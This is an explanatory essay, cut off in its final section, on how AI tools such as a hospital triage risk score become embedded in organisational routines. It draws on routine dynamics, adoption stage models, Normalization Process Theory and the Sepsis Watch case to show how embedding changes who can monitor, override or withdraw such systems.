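# How AI systems become embedded in organisational routines, and what that means for oversight

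## Routines, embedding and oversight: the basic ideas

Organisations do much of their work through routines, which are recognisable patterns of action that several people repeatedly carry out together, such as triaging patients, approving loans or hiring staff. When an organisation adopts an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it often begins as a separate tool that some people consult and others ignore. Embedding happens when the system becomes part of a routine, so that people organise the work around it and stop treating it as new. Oversight is the ability to monitor a system in use, to correct it or its output, and to withdraw it. Embedding matters for oversight because the people who would have to notice a fault, or work without the system for a week, are the same people who have come to organise their work around it.

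In a hypothetical hospital, a triage desk at the emergency entrance sorts arriving patients by urgency. A nurse asks what is wrong, measures pulse and blood pressure, assigns a category and sends the patient to a cubicle or the waiting room. The hospital then buys software that uses the nurse's entries and the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient will deteriorate within a day. The company that supplies the software is the provider, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer.

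### What a routine is

People change routines as they perform them, though for much of the twentieth century scholars of organisations treated routines as mechanical. In 1958 James March and Herbert Simon described them as "performance programs", fixed responses to a defined stimulus, and in 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared them to genes that determine which firms survive. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (2021), recount how fieldwork changed this view. In 1994 Brian Pentland and Henry Rueter found more variety in how people performed routines than earlier research had acknowledged. In 2000 Martha Feldman found that people repair a routine when it gives a bad result, expand it when a result opens a new possibility, and strive to improve it when the result falls short of their ideals. At the triage desk, a nurse who re-enters a pulse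 because the score looks absurd is repairing the routine. If, without being told to, she starts using the score to decide who gets a heart trace first, she is expanding it.

Feldman and Pentland, in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), turned such observations into a theory. Their short definition of a routine, as given on the website of Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines* project, is a repetitive, recognisable pattern of interdependent action by multiple actors. They distinguish two aspects. The ostensive aspect is the pattern people have in mind, such as the shared idea that a triage nurse asks, measures, categorises and sends on. The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular place and time, such as what the nurse on duty did with a confused man at ten past three this morning. A routine needs both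 the idea, which lets people recognise and reproduce the pattern, and the performances, which carry it out. Performances also shape the idea. If the night shift keeps sending elderly patients who have fallen straight to a cubicle, staff eventually come to understand night triage that way.

Researchers have disagreed about how artefacts, such as forms, software and written rules, fit into this theory. In 2005, Pentland and Feldman placed them outside the system that generates a routine, because scholars kept mistaking the written procedure for the routine itself. This gave some readers the impression that people could act without artefacts, and in 2011 Luciana D'Adderio put them back inside the system. In her account, a written procedure almost never describes the work exactly or dictates it completely, and how far it shapes the work depends on the people, objects and aims around it. The risk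 score is an artefact in this sense. Installing it does not change what the nurses understand triage to be, or what they do, until somebody acts on it. After that, an accurate description of triage at this desk has to include it.

The records of a routine may not show how the work was done. In 1983, Lucy Suchman studied an office procedure for filing documents in triplicate, which had seven clearly defined steps. The actual filing was much messier. Feldman and colleagues conclude from her study that staff used practical sense to make it look, at the end, as if they had followed the steps in order. A hospital manager who reads the triage log sees a score followed by a category. The log would look the same if the nurse had chosen the category first and opened the score afterwards because the software required it.

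Researchers disagree about the vocabulary. In *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*, a review written in Japanese, Matsubayashi (2025) finds that the meaning of "ostensive" has shifted in stages since 2003 and remains ambiguous. In 2016 Feldman proposed the term "patterning" for the activity of making patterns, which Matsubayashi reads as in effect giving up the original definition. The disagreement is about how far a pattern exists apart from the actions that make it. To locate an AI system in a piece of work, it is enough to distinguish what people take the work to be, what they do, and the things they do it with.

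### Purchase, use and embedding

A hospital buys an AI triage score when it signs the contract, and starts using it when nurses open it and sometimes act on it. Embedding shows mainly in the arrangements around the software. The handover form gains a box for the score, the doctor on call asks for the number before asking about the patient, and the rota puts one nurse at the desk instead of two. Nurses who joined last year have only ever done triage with the score on the screen. The end point of this process is called normalisation in Normalization Process Theory, a sociological account of the work people do to make a new practice ordinary.

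A software failure shows the difference between buying a system, using it and embedding it. Suppose the score is unavailable for an afternoon. If the hospital has only bought the system, nobody notices. If nurses use the score, some of them grumble and carry on. If the score is embedded, the desk has to improvise, because the queue is no longer in order, a box on the form is empty, and one nurse is doing work that the rota had divided between a person and the software.

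How often staff use an AI system is a poor measure of how embedded it is. In one hospital, nurses may click on the system's score for every patient because the screen will not advance otherwise, but give it no weight. In another, nobody may look at the score for weeks while the software uses it to sort the waiting list. Usage statistics would wrongly rank the system as more embedded in the first hospital.

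A tool can be hard to give up even when people vary in how they use it. Jennifer Howard-Grenville, in *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines* (2005), used participant observation at a high-tech manufacturer to study why routines persist even when people perform them flexibly. The flexibility came from people approaching the same routine with different intentions, but routines are also embedded in other structures of technology, coordination and culture. Nurses at the desk may weigh the score differently from one patient to the next, yet the hospital may still find it very hard to remove because bed planning on the wards now depends on it.

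### Two ways of explaining how a system becomes embedded

Suppose that after two years one hospital has embedded the score and another has let it lapse. One researcher could measure many hospitals and report that more training goes with more use. The simplest version of this claim is the equation use = a + b × training, where b is the rise in use for each extra hour of training. Another researcher could reconstruct what happened, and in what order. For example, a patient with a low triage category collapses in the waiting room. An inquiry finds that the score had been high and that nobody had opened it. The chief nurse makes recording the score compulsory, so the form gets a box for it. Because the score is now on every form, the bed manager begins to sort by it, and the hospital removes the second nurse in the next budget round.

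In 1982 Lawrence Mohr named these two kinds of explanation variance theory and process theory. As Shaw and Jarvenpaa explain in *Process Models in Information Systems*, a variance model links variables, which can increase or decrease, and treats the link as stable. A process model links events, which either happen or do not, in a sequence that leads from a precursor to an outcome, though outside forces can divert it. Mohr added that in a variance model a change in the cause is necessary and sufficient for a change in the effect, while in a process model each event is necessary for the next but does not guarantee it. For example, the box would not have been added to the form without the inquiry, but the inquiry could equally have ended in a reprimand instead.

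The contrast is less sharp than Mohr wanted. Shaw and Jarvenpaa leave his point about necessity out of their scheme because they think it rests on debatable assumptions about causality. They also reject his view that models mixing variables and events are inferior. One of their examples is a 1989 study of systems development by Michael Newman and Rajiv Sabherwal. It followed a sequence of events from proposal to evaluation while also tracking how threatened users felt and how power was divided between users and developers. Both changed during the project, and a project that began in conflict could end in cooperation. A sensible account of the triage desk would also mix the two, treating the nurses' workload as a variable and the inquiry as an event.

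*How IT Creates Business Value*, a paper on why investment in computers pays off for only some firms, argues that process explanations are useful when the same conditions produce an outcome only some of the time. M. Lynne Markus and Daniel Robey had already examined the causal structure of theories about computers and organisations in *Information Technology and Organizational Change* (1988), and had called for more process models. Langley, Smallman and colleagues add a practical argument in *Process Studies of Change in Organization and Management* (2013). They observe that knowing practice B is generally better than practice A reveals almost nothing about how to get from A to B, and that the move itself may cost so much that B no longer seems worth having.

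Wanda Orlikowski's 1996 account of a customer service department, which Shaw and Jarvenpaa retell, shows what a good process study can reveal. Specialists began to enter and transfer calls electronically, as management intended. They then started dealing with one another through the system too, which nobody had planned, and began to help on each other's calls unasked. Face-to-face contact fell, and staff became uncertain about the etiquette of helping. They worked out protocols for it, and managers rewrote their evaluation criteria to reward the new behaviour. A correlation between collaboration and uncertainty would have captured only one part of this sequence. However, a study of one department cannot show how often the same first step leads to the same outcome, and a researcher who already knows the outcome can usually find a path to it. Claims about how common or how large an effect is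 still need counts and comparisons.

Knowing the order of events is particularly useful for oversight. If a survey established that well-trained nurses catch more wrong scores, the hospital would still not know when it lost the staff who could have run the desk without the score, or whether anyone could have foreseen that loss.

### Who can monitor, correct and withdraw

Definitions of human oversight share a core of monitoring and intervention. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one human operator monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes monitoring and intervening, and adds that oversight is deliberate, so somebody must assign it,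 and usually distributed over several people and organisations. It defines intervention broadly, from correcting one output to halting a process or redesigning the system.

That last category is best split into overrides and withdrawal. An override is a departure from a system's output, as when a nurse who disagrees with the score assigns another category, which takes seconds. Withdrawal means removing the system altogether, which for the score would require a new form, a new rota and perhaps retraining half the staff. Embedding could easily make withdrawal prohibitively difficult while leaving overrides as easy as ever, and using one term for both would hide this difference.

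The people who oversee a system also differ. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, because an operator can still act before an output takes effect. But a nurse sees patients one at a time. If the score is ten points too low for patients with kidney disease, each case looks to her like an ordinary error, and only someone who compares hundreds of cases can find the fault. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a systemic layer, in which developers and others monitor aggregate behaviour, and a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. In their example of compliance, a hospital's own officer uses patient reports to mandate retraining of the model. An outside regulator knows less about any one hospital but can compare many. For the triage desk, the abilities are distributed roughly as follows.

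| | Monitor | Correct | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, on one case | Compares the score with the patient at the desk | Overrides the score | Disregards the score for this patient |
| Manager, across cases | Compares past scores with what happened to the patients | Changes the desk's rules, or has the provider adjust the model | Switches the software off and reorganises the desk |
| Regulator, across organisations | Collects incident reports from hospitals and the provider | Orders the provider or the hospitals to remedy a fault | Takes the product off the market |

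The law determines what a regulator may do in any cell of the bottom row. The top row also increasingly depends on the law. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems.

A person given a role in the table may still be unable to do the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), adopts four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see when to intervene), self-control (which fatigue, for example, can remove) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). The triage nurse may have the override button but lack the knowledge, or may have both but be too tired at the end of a twelve-hour shift to use them well. Motivation is fragile too. In workshops that Faas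 and colleagues ran, experts had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

People can also meet some of these requirements but not others. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group could see how Ofqual applied the algorithm but, as the EDPS notes, had no power to change this.

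The risk score is easy to oversee in one respect, because it gives a single number per patient, which a nurse can compare with the patient in front of her. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with software tools, with little or no approval of each step, so she has no single output to check. If an agent reads the record, orders a blood test, books a cubicle and messages the ward, it is not obvious what the nurse's row in the table would apply to. Gaube and colleagues count systems that act over several steps among the new difficulties for oversight.

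Embedding could strengthen these abilities, weaken them, or move them to other people, and the triage desk shows how each could happen. After two years, the manager has evidence from scores and outcomes that did not exist in the first month, and nurses may have learned which patients the software misjudges. But nurses may also have stopped checking, and the colleague who could take over if the system failed may be gone. The ability to correct errors may also have moved from nurses, who once fixed a wrong category at the desk, to the provider, who changes the model some months later for every hospital at once.

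## Stage models from purchase to routine use

The best-known model of how an organisation moves from considering software to relying on it has six stages. Randolph Cooper and Robert Zmud used it in *Information Technology Implementation Research* (1990), building on a scheme Zmud had published with Tae Kwon three years earlier. Each stage consists of an activity and a result, and the organisation moves to the next stage when it achieves the result.

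| Stage | What people do | What marks its end |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Look for problems worth solving and technology that might solve them | They match a technology to a use |
| Adoption | Negotiate over whether the organisation should back it | Managers commit money and staff |
| Adaptation | Install the system, revise procedures and train staff | The system is ready for use |
| Acceptance | Persuade staff to commit to using it | Staff use the system in their work |
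| Routinisation | Encourage use as a normal activity | Staff no longer find the system out of the ordinary, and managers have adjusted the organisation's governance to it |
| Infusion | Use the system more fully and connect it with other work | The organisation uses the system to its fullest potential |

At the hypothetical triage desk, signing the contract for the risk score completes only the second stage, adoption. The new box on the handover form is part of routinisation. Infusion starts when the bed manager sorts by the score, because the hospital is then using it beyond the task it was bought for. Most of the embedding therefore happens in the last two stages, long after the purchase.

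It is hard to tell when infusion is complete, because nobody knows a system's fullest potential in advance. This was already a problem for software in 1990, and it is worse for an AI system whose provider keeps releasing new versions. An update can extend what the installed system can do without anyone in the hospital making a new adoption decision.

Cooper and Zmud tested part of the scheme on material requirements planning, software that works out from a production schedule which parts a factory needs and when. In a random sample of US manufacturing firms, the interaction between managers' tasks and the technology affected adoption but did not seem to affect infusion. They concluded that models of rational choice may help to explain why firms adopt a technology, while models of politics and learning may be more useful for explaining how fully they use it. By analogy, the hospital might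 have bought the score because it fitted the desk's work. Whether the bed manager comes to rely on the score might depend more on who controls the beds and what staff have learned to do with it.

This gives the stage model limited support. Failing to find an effect on infusion is weaker evidence than finding one on adoption. The study also compared firms on only two of the six stages, and did not follow them to see whether they went through all six in order.

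### How new practices became permanent in public agencies

Robert Yin studied the same problem by tracing the histories of practices old enough to have lasted or disappeared. His 1978 report for the American research institute RAND, *Changing Urban Bureaucracies*, traces six types of innovation in city services, including police computer systems and computer-assisted teaching. He returned to the subject in a 1981 article. According to Buckstead's *A Critique of Life Histories of Innovation* (1987), the research combined case studies in 19 urban areas with telephone interviews at 90 other sites, and deliberately included innovations that agencies had adopted 10 or 15 years earlier.

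Yin looked for ten organisational events, which he divided into passages and cycles. A passage is a change of status, such as a move from temporary funding to a permanent budget line. A cycle is a recurring event that the practice survives, such as the annual budget round or the replacement of the staff who introduced it. The more passages and cycles a practice had been through, the more routinised Yin considered it.

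He also described three broad stages, called improvisation, expansion and disappearance. In the last, the practice continues but people stop regarding it as new. *Dissemination and implementation of suicide prevention training in one Scottish region* uses this idea to interpret what trainers said at follow-up. One trainer, who taught the course to student nurses at a university, said "it's almost as if it's become part of the programme".

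Most of Yin's events leave a record, so a hospital manager could check for them without asking nurses how normal the triage score feels to them. The manager could find out whether an innovation fund still pays for the score, whether job descriptions mention it, and whether it outlasted the consultant who championed it.

Buckstead, who wrote his critique for a course in public administration, objected that Yin's article lists the 109 sites but shows almost none of the data from them. It gives chronologies for four cases, and readers cannot tell how typical they are. He also asked whether the events cause a practice to become routine or merely reflect that it has. This is a serious problem for the theory. A permanent budget line might lead nurses to rely on the score by persuading them that it will stay, or managments might grant the line because nurses already rely on the score. A manager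 worried about oversight has less need to settle this, because either way the budget line is a sign that withdrawing the score has become harder.

Later research distinguished routinisation from institutionalisation, which a simple count of events combines. In *A framework and a measurement instrument for sustainability of work practices*, Slaghuis, Strating and colleagues (2011) use "routinisation" for the way people's shared principles and actual practice come to reinforce each other, and "institutionalisation" for the gradual adaptation of the surroundings, including training, manuals, equipment and formal occasions for reviewing the work. They surveyed former members of improvement teams in Dutch long-term care at least a year after the teams had finished. For the 112 respondents from 63 teams, a statistical model with two dimensions fitted better than a model with one. The sample is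 small and came from the teams that chose to reply, but the distinction is useful because nurses may consult a score out of habit when no manual mentions it, or ignore one that has a detailed hospital protocol.

None of this explains what keeps a new practice going until it becomes routine. For *Integrating new practices* (2015), Brewster, Curry and colleagues interviewed 90 people in 2014 at ten American hospitals that were trying to reduce readmissions. Where a practice lasted, a few key staff had typically kept it going for up to a year by monitoring it, reminding colleagues and dealing with complaints. One quality manager described attending every bedside care conference for six months, then making random checks with a checklist for about three more.

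More permanent supports then took over from these people: new norms, performance standards or automation. If staff found the practice rewarding, as nurses did with follow-up calls to discharged patients, attitudes and norms changed. If staff saw no benefit to themselves, hospitals relied on performance standards for complex tasks such as managing medication, and on automation for simple ones such as vaccination. None of the practices was an AI system. The interviewees were the people most closely involved in the effort, so they may have overestimated how much persistence mattered.

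The end of the holding period matters for oversight because close attention ends with it. A manager at one hospital said of its multidisciplinary rounds, "It's not something we talk about every month when we meet anymore". That is reasonable for ward rounds, but a risk score can become less accurate as the patients or the record system change, so its errors may grow after the people who watched it most closely have moved on. The people watching the rounds were also mainly checking whether colleagues followed the new practice. With a risk score, even full compliance would not have shown whether the score was accurate.

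### The gap between buying and using

Many organisations buy a technology but never get as far as using it routinely. *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999) calls the result an assimilation gap. The gap at any given time is the number of organisations that have acquired the technology by then minus the number that have deployed it.

In this invented example, 100 hospitals could buy the triage score, and a hospital counts as having deployed it once nurses use it for at least half of their patients. The figures show how the curves might develop.

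| End of year | Hospitals that have bought it | Hospitals that have deployed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 55 | 12 | 43 |
| 4 | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| 5 | 85 | 30 | 55 |

After five years, adoption looks nearly complete if measured by purchases, but fewer than a third of hospitals have deployed the score. Part of the gap is delay, because recent buyers have not had time to deploy it. But 55 hospitals had bought the score by the end of year 3, and only 30 hospitals in total had deployed it by the end of year 5. If deployment takes at most two years when it happens, at least 25 of those 55 have stalled.

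Fichman and Kemerer applied their measure to three technologies for building software. The gap was very wide for computer-aided software engineering tools, which automate parts of software design. It was more moderate, but still significant, for relational databases and for fourth-generation programming languages, which aim to let programmers write less code. Relational databases have since become ordinary business software, so a technology with a moderate gap can still succeed eventually.

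They suggest that two characteristics make a large gap between purchase and deployment more likely. The first is increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more organisations use it, which can encourage firms to buy early. The second is a knowledge barrier, meaning that the technology is hard to learn to use well, which delays deployment. AI could plausibly have both, but their study ended long before current systems existed, so it cannot show how large the gap is for AI.

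There is some evidence of such a gap in the history of AI. Uren and Edwards (2022), in *Technology readiness and the organizational journey towards AI adoption*, report that many of the commercial expert systems described in the 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists, turned out not to be in operational use. Some firms abandoned theirs because the system did not address a problem users thought important, or because the surrounding computer systems changed. Expert systems that were part of a larger information system were more likely to succeed. More recently, Nair, Nygren and colleagues (2025), in *Critical activities for successful implementation and adoption of AI in healthcare*, had to choose their four Swedish cases by convenience because so few AI systems had entered routine care.

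Surveys of AI adoption mostly do not show whether use has become routine. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey has asked firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. A shop where one employee drafted an advertisement with a chatbot and a bank where an AI system screens every loan application would both answer yes. Unlike purchase figures, the question does measure current use, so the share of firms answering yes can fall if firms stop using AI. A cumulative deployment curve would not show that decline, because it keeps counting organisations that have dropped their systems.

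The consultancy McKinsey asks about deployment in more detail in its surveys, but it too relies on what respondents report about their own organisations. Uren and Edwards cite its 2020 survey, in which half of respondents said their organisation had deployed AI in at least one function. That figure predates the spread of generative AI, and deployment in one function might mean use by a single team. McKinsey has since also asked whether firms are scaling agents, which indicates whether use is spreading. To measure embedding, researchers would have to ask what a firm would need to rebuild if the agents were gone.

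Staff can also come to rely on AI that their organisation never acquired. A nurse might summarise patient notes with a chatbot on her own phone, for example. Her colleagues may copy her, and the practice could be routine on the ward before any manager has considered adopting it. A stage model that begins with a search for solutions and a decision to invest would not cover this case, and a hospital whose only record of its AI systems is a list of contracts would miss it too.

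### A stage model for agents

In *Agentic AI as a System within Systems*, Sekar and Tech (2026) argue that research still treats AI mainly as a tool or decision aid, and that this limits what it can explain about systems that can act on their own. They propose four stages through which an agent develops from a peripheral support tool into an actor embedded in the organisation, and mechanisms that drive the transitions. They present the model as a diagnostic tool for anticipating how roles, authority and governance will have to change.

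In Cooper and Zmud's scheme, people use a system more and more, but it remains a tool. Sekar and Tech focus on how the system's own status changes. For example, a triage agent might at first only draft the nurse's notes, then two years later order blood tests without asking anyone. If it handled every patient at both times, usage figures would not show how much its authority had grown.

The model is conceptual and untested. It is based on qualitative research, practitioners' insight and established organisational theory. It is not yet known whether agents in real organisations go through four stages, or whether the stages are the same in different organisations. A test would have to follow several agents over time, including some that organisations restricted or removed, and record when each gained or lost the power to act.

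### Loops, stalls and reversals

The usual objection to stage models is that real cases do not proceed in stages. Van de Ven (1991), in *The Process of Adopting Innovations in Organizations*, raised this objection to Everett Rogers's influential model of how innovations spread. In Rogers's model, a potential user becomes aware of an innovation, takes an interest, evaluates it, tries it and then adopts or rejects it. Van de Ven accepts that the model works well for individuals, such as farmers taking up a recommended practice. He finds the results mixed for organisations, because departments compete over priorities and may use an adoption decision for their own purposes.

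He illustrates this with a British hospital-design team that chose a standard package placing all treatment in a central location. The doctors on the team contributed little during the early design work. They realised very late how much the new building would alter their working conditions and their control over their work. Their intervention forced structural changes while the hospital was being commissioned, long after the team had formally settled on its design.

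Van de Ven also examined three successful innovations in American hospitals, including a new technology in a neonatal intensive care unit and alternative work schedules for nurses. Preparation often took three years or more, and many of the early events were unrelated to adoption. Once adoption began, activity branched out in several directions and staff modified the innovations to suit local conditions. Setbacks were frequent and could lead either to rejection or to a reinvented version. Under Rogers's model, many of these features would count as signs of failure, yet all three hospitals succeeded. Van de Ven acknowledges that three successes, with no failures for comparison, cannot show why innovations succeed, and he draws on a wider research programme at Minnesota for support.

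Some researchers defend a fixed order. *Factors influencing open government data post-adoption in the public sector* argues that organisations should go through the stages in sequence, because rushing acceptance may prevent routinisation. *An innovation-diffusion view of implementation of enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems* (2002) applied the six-stage model to six manufacturing firms and found that it described how they had introduced software for running the whole business. But all six had the software in place, so the study left out firms that gave up partway.

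Yin concluded that it mattered whether passages and cycles occurred, but that their order was not essential. As Buckstead points out, this is hard to reconcile with Yin's own diagram, which assigns particular events to particular stages. But his conclusion fits what managers can usually observe. The triage score might have a permanent budget line while half the nurses still resist it, or the bed manager might depend on it before the hospital has finished training the night shift. Assigning the hospital to stage four or stage five would hide such combinations.

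Uren and Edwards offer another way to describe non-linear movement, treating AI adoption as a sequence or suite of projects. The triage score might be routine at the desk while its use for bed planning is still a pilot and a version for children has just failed. Each use would have its own position and could go backwards without the others.

Stage models are therefore easiest to defend as a diagnostic aid. A manager can use them to check conditions such as whether staff now see the system as ordinary and whether governance has been adjusted to it, but not to predict that the next stage will follow. Used this way, a stage model is compatible with many cases that loop or reverse, but it also makes fewer claims that evidence could contradict.

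### What controls at purchase miss

Organisations often examine a system most thoroughly before they buy it, when they can still choose another product or none. This is not enough, because adoption is only the second stage in the six-stage model, and the later stages change both what people do with the system and what depends on it. The adaptation stage may be brief. Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski found in 1994 that most changes to new technologies came in a short period after installation.

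Suppose that before signing the contract the hospital checked how well the score predicted deterioration within a day. That check was relevant to sorting patients at the entrance, but it was not designed to show whether the score predicts how long a patient will need a bed, which matters once the bed manager uses it. Removing the second nurse also changes the consequences of an error, because there is one fewer person who might notice that a patient's score is misleadingly low. The hospital buys nothing in either case, so a procedure triggered by purchases would not start a new assessment.

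In Cooper and Zmud's study, the features of the work that explained why firms adopted planning software did not seem to explain how fully they went on to use it. If this carries over to AI, an assessment made at purchase may be a poor guide to how a system will eventually be used, even if it was accurate at the time.

Nair and colleagues reviewed 30 articles on real implementations of AI in healthcare and interviewed experts, as well as staff who had worked on the Swedish projects. They compared these accounts with the Quality Implementation Framework, a general guide that groups 14 activities into four phases. They found all four phases relevant but recommended adding a separate phase for governance and sustainability to maintain the system's long-term effect. This recommendation is drawn from experience and does not establish that hospitals with such a phase catch more faults.

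Organisations could tie reviews to the kinds of event that Yin counted. A hospital, for example, could require a new assessment when another department starts to use the score, when a job description first mentions it, or when a budget proposal removes a post because of it. Most of these changes need someone's approval anyway, so the assessment could be done then. This would still miss informal uses, because a bed manager can start sorting patients by the score without anyone's permission.

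For agents, the most useful trigger for a review is probably a change in what the system may do without approval. An administrator might need only a few seconds to change a setting so that the triage agent can order blood tests, and the purchasing records would not show the change. If the hospital reviews the agent only when the contract comes up for renewal, the agent could order tests for years after being assessed only for note-taking.

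## The work people do to make a new tool normal

Stage models put the events of embedding in order, but they leave out most of what staff do to get from one stage to the next. Normalization Process Theory (NPT) is a theory of that work. It grew out of research on why British health services had trouble adopting telemedicine. May and Finch (2009) set out its general form in *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices*. In *Normalisation Process Theory*, May, Finch and Rapley (2026) brought together parts that they and others had published separately over 25 years. The 2026 account had not yet been peer reviewed when it came out in June.

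In NPT, work means any deliberate effort people make to reach a goal. At the triage desk, persuading a sceptical doctor to take the risk score seriously would count as work just as much as typing in the pulse the software needs.

### Three propositions and four mechanisms

May and Finch argue that practices become embedded because people work, individually and together, to implement them. They say this work operates through four mechanisms, meaning processes that bring about or prevent a change, and that a practice continues only while people keep investing in it. May, Finch and Rapley keep this structure but give more weight to context, to explain why the same tool can succeed in one hospital and fail in another. Success depends partly on how far users can adapt the tool and how far the organisation can make room for it.

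Each mechanism answers a question about the work, which Northumbria University's *Theory behind NPT* puts in plain terms.

| Mechanism | Question it answers | What people invest | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | What is the work? | Meaning | Staff cannot explain what the tool is for or how it differs from what they did before |
| Cognitive participation | Who does the work? | Commitment | The people needed to use the tool never commit to it, or its champions leave |
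| Collective action | How does the work get done? | Effort | Staff lack the time, skills or support to use the tool properly |
| Reflexive monitoring | How do people understand the work? | Comprehension | Nobody appraises the effects, or staff conclude that the tool is not worth using and withdraw |

May and Finch illustrate the mechanisms with a British service in which dermatologists diagnosed skin conditions from digital images instead of in person. The doctors agreed at first on what the new practice was, but coherence failed once they used it and found they had lost what they used to learn from meeting the patient. Participation was uneven because nurses sometimes had no choice about joining, while consultants could negotiate. As for collective action, people still trusted one another, but the doctors grew less confident in remote diagnosis as they struggled to make sense of the images.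 The service also added work to the clinics and never fitted in with the rest of their practice.

A failure of collective action can easily mislead an evaluator. If triage nurses enter each pulse an hour late, the risk score will perform badly, and the hospital may drop software that would have worked. May, Finch and Rapley regard this as one of the most important ways implementation fails. Their warning is sensible, but it also lets anyone promoting a poor tool claim that staff never used it properly. An evaluator needs separate evidence about how staff used the tool and how accurate it was when they used it as intended.

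### Why embedding is never finished

The mechanisms affect one another and can reverse. If nurses decide that the score is useless, they stop championing it, then stop using it, and eventually dispute whether it ever had a purpose. Staff turnover can have a similar effect, because new colleagues missed the discussions that gave the tool its meaning. May, Finch and Rapley therefore hold that embedding is "never completely achieved", though they also call normalisation the point at which a practice can no longer be told apart from routine. The two claims are compatible if a practice counts as normal once people maintain it through ordinary work and no longer through a special project.

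Their best evidence for this comes from the MOVE trial in Melbourne, which did not involve AI. Nurses who visit new mothers used a checklist to help women disclose domestic violence. In the first year, women in the trial group were about 3 times as likely as women in the comparison group to receive help with safety planning. By the third year, after the trial's support had ended, they were about 4.2 times as likely to receive it, and 81 per cent of nurses were still using the checklist.

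The theory fits AI systems imperfectly here, because a risk score can go on sorting the waiting list unwatched, whereas a paper checklist has no effect once nurses stop filling it in. That an AI system is still running is therefore weaker evidence that people are still putting in effort than it would be for most of the practices from which NPT was developed. Their effort to understand what the system is doing is the most likely to lapse unnoticed.

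### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made it work

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch, to catch sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often find hard to diagnose. Many other American hospitals use a sepsis model sold by the records company Epic. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that Duke's hospital has about 80,000 emergency visits a year, and that over 20 per cent of adults admitted through the emergency department develop sepsis by Duke's definition. The developers built their model using data from 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, it estimates the chance that a patient will meet that definition within the next four hours.

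*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist and co-author of that paper, also studied the people around the system. Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke during development, and *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) followed the system into use. These are detailed accounts by researchers who worked closely with the hospital, so they are better evidence of what the work involved than of whether Sepsis Watch was good for patients. Elish and Watkins call the work "repair", but the four mechanisms of NPT can be applied to it one at a time.

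Coherence was strong among the people who built the system. Clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow while the model was still in development, so they could agree on what an alert was for and what should happen next. Coherence was weaker at the bedside, where everyone knew the system's purpose but nobody could explain a particular warning. According to the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, and the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

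Participation depended on the hospital's rapid response nurses, who had to take the warnings to doctors. This went against the usual hierarchy, because a nurse was now bringing a doctor a computer's assessment of the doctor's own patient. Some doctors were indifferent and others suspicious. The hospital could assign the nurses to the task, but it largely left them to win over the doctors themselves.

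Collective action included much unplanned work. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, summarises a six-month pilot in which an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. Nurses had to fit conversations about these patients into a busy department. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a recorded talk with Sarro and a Duke programme manager, describes how the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules and repaired social norms and expectations that the system had upset. Elish and Watkins found that the nurses did most of this repair work and that organisations often overlook and undervalue it. A hospital that copied the software and the official workflow without these nurses would have only part of the system.

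Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the conversation between nurse and doctor matters. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) examined a different model in two emergency departments. After the model was introduced, the share of patients who received the recommended package of sepsis care rose by 5 percentage points, and deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling the doctor they were concerned, which happened in about 55 per cent of cases. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and nurses may have been quicker to speak up about patients who were plainly ill.

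For reflexive monitoring, Duke had figures from its pilot, but some of them show very little about care. For example, the system ran 99.34 per cent of the time, which measures the software's reliability. According to the 2025 review, Sepsis Watch improved compliance with treatment standards. However, the review's figures, such as 62 per cent of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, describe care before the system arrived, so they cannot show an improvement.

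Sepsis Watch was still in use when Elish and Watkins published their report, and WIRED gave the nurses much of the credit. But the doctors' suspicion, which the nurses had to overcome, was also a kind of check, because a doctor who asks why the system flagged a patient might discover that it should not have. Skill at getting doctors to accept warnings helps patients when the warnings are right, but it would also make doctors more likely to accept a wrong one.

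### A tool that staff used for years without taking it up

The work of making a tool normal can stall, as it did with a Swedish triage system. Patients described their problem in an online questionnaire, and the system produced a summary, an urgency rating and a list of possible diagnoses for staff to read before contacting them. It was a commercial prediction tool that used machine learning, not a chatbot. *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care* (Larsson, Siira and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 professionals, including eight doctors and three nurses, at two primary care settings between March and May 2023. The organisations had introduced the system at least three to five years earlier, long enough for it to have become routine.

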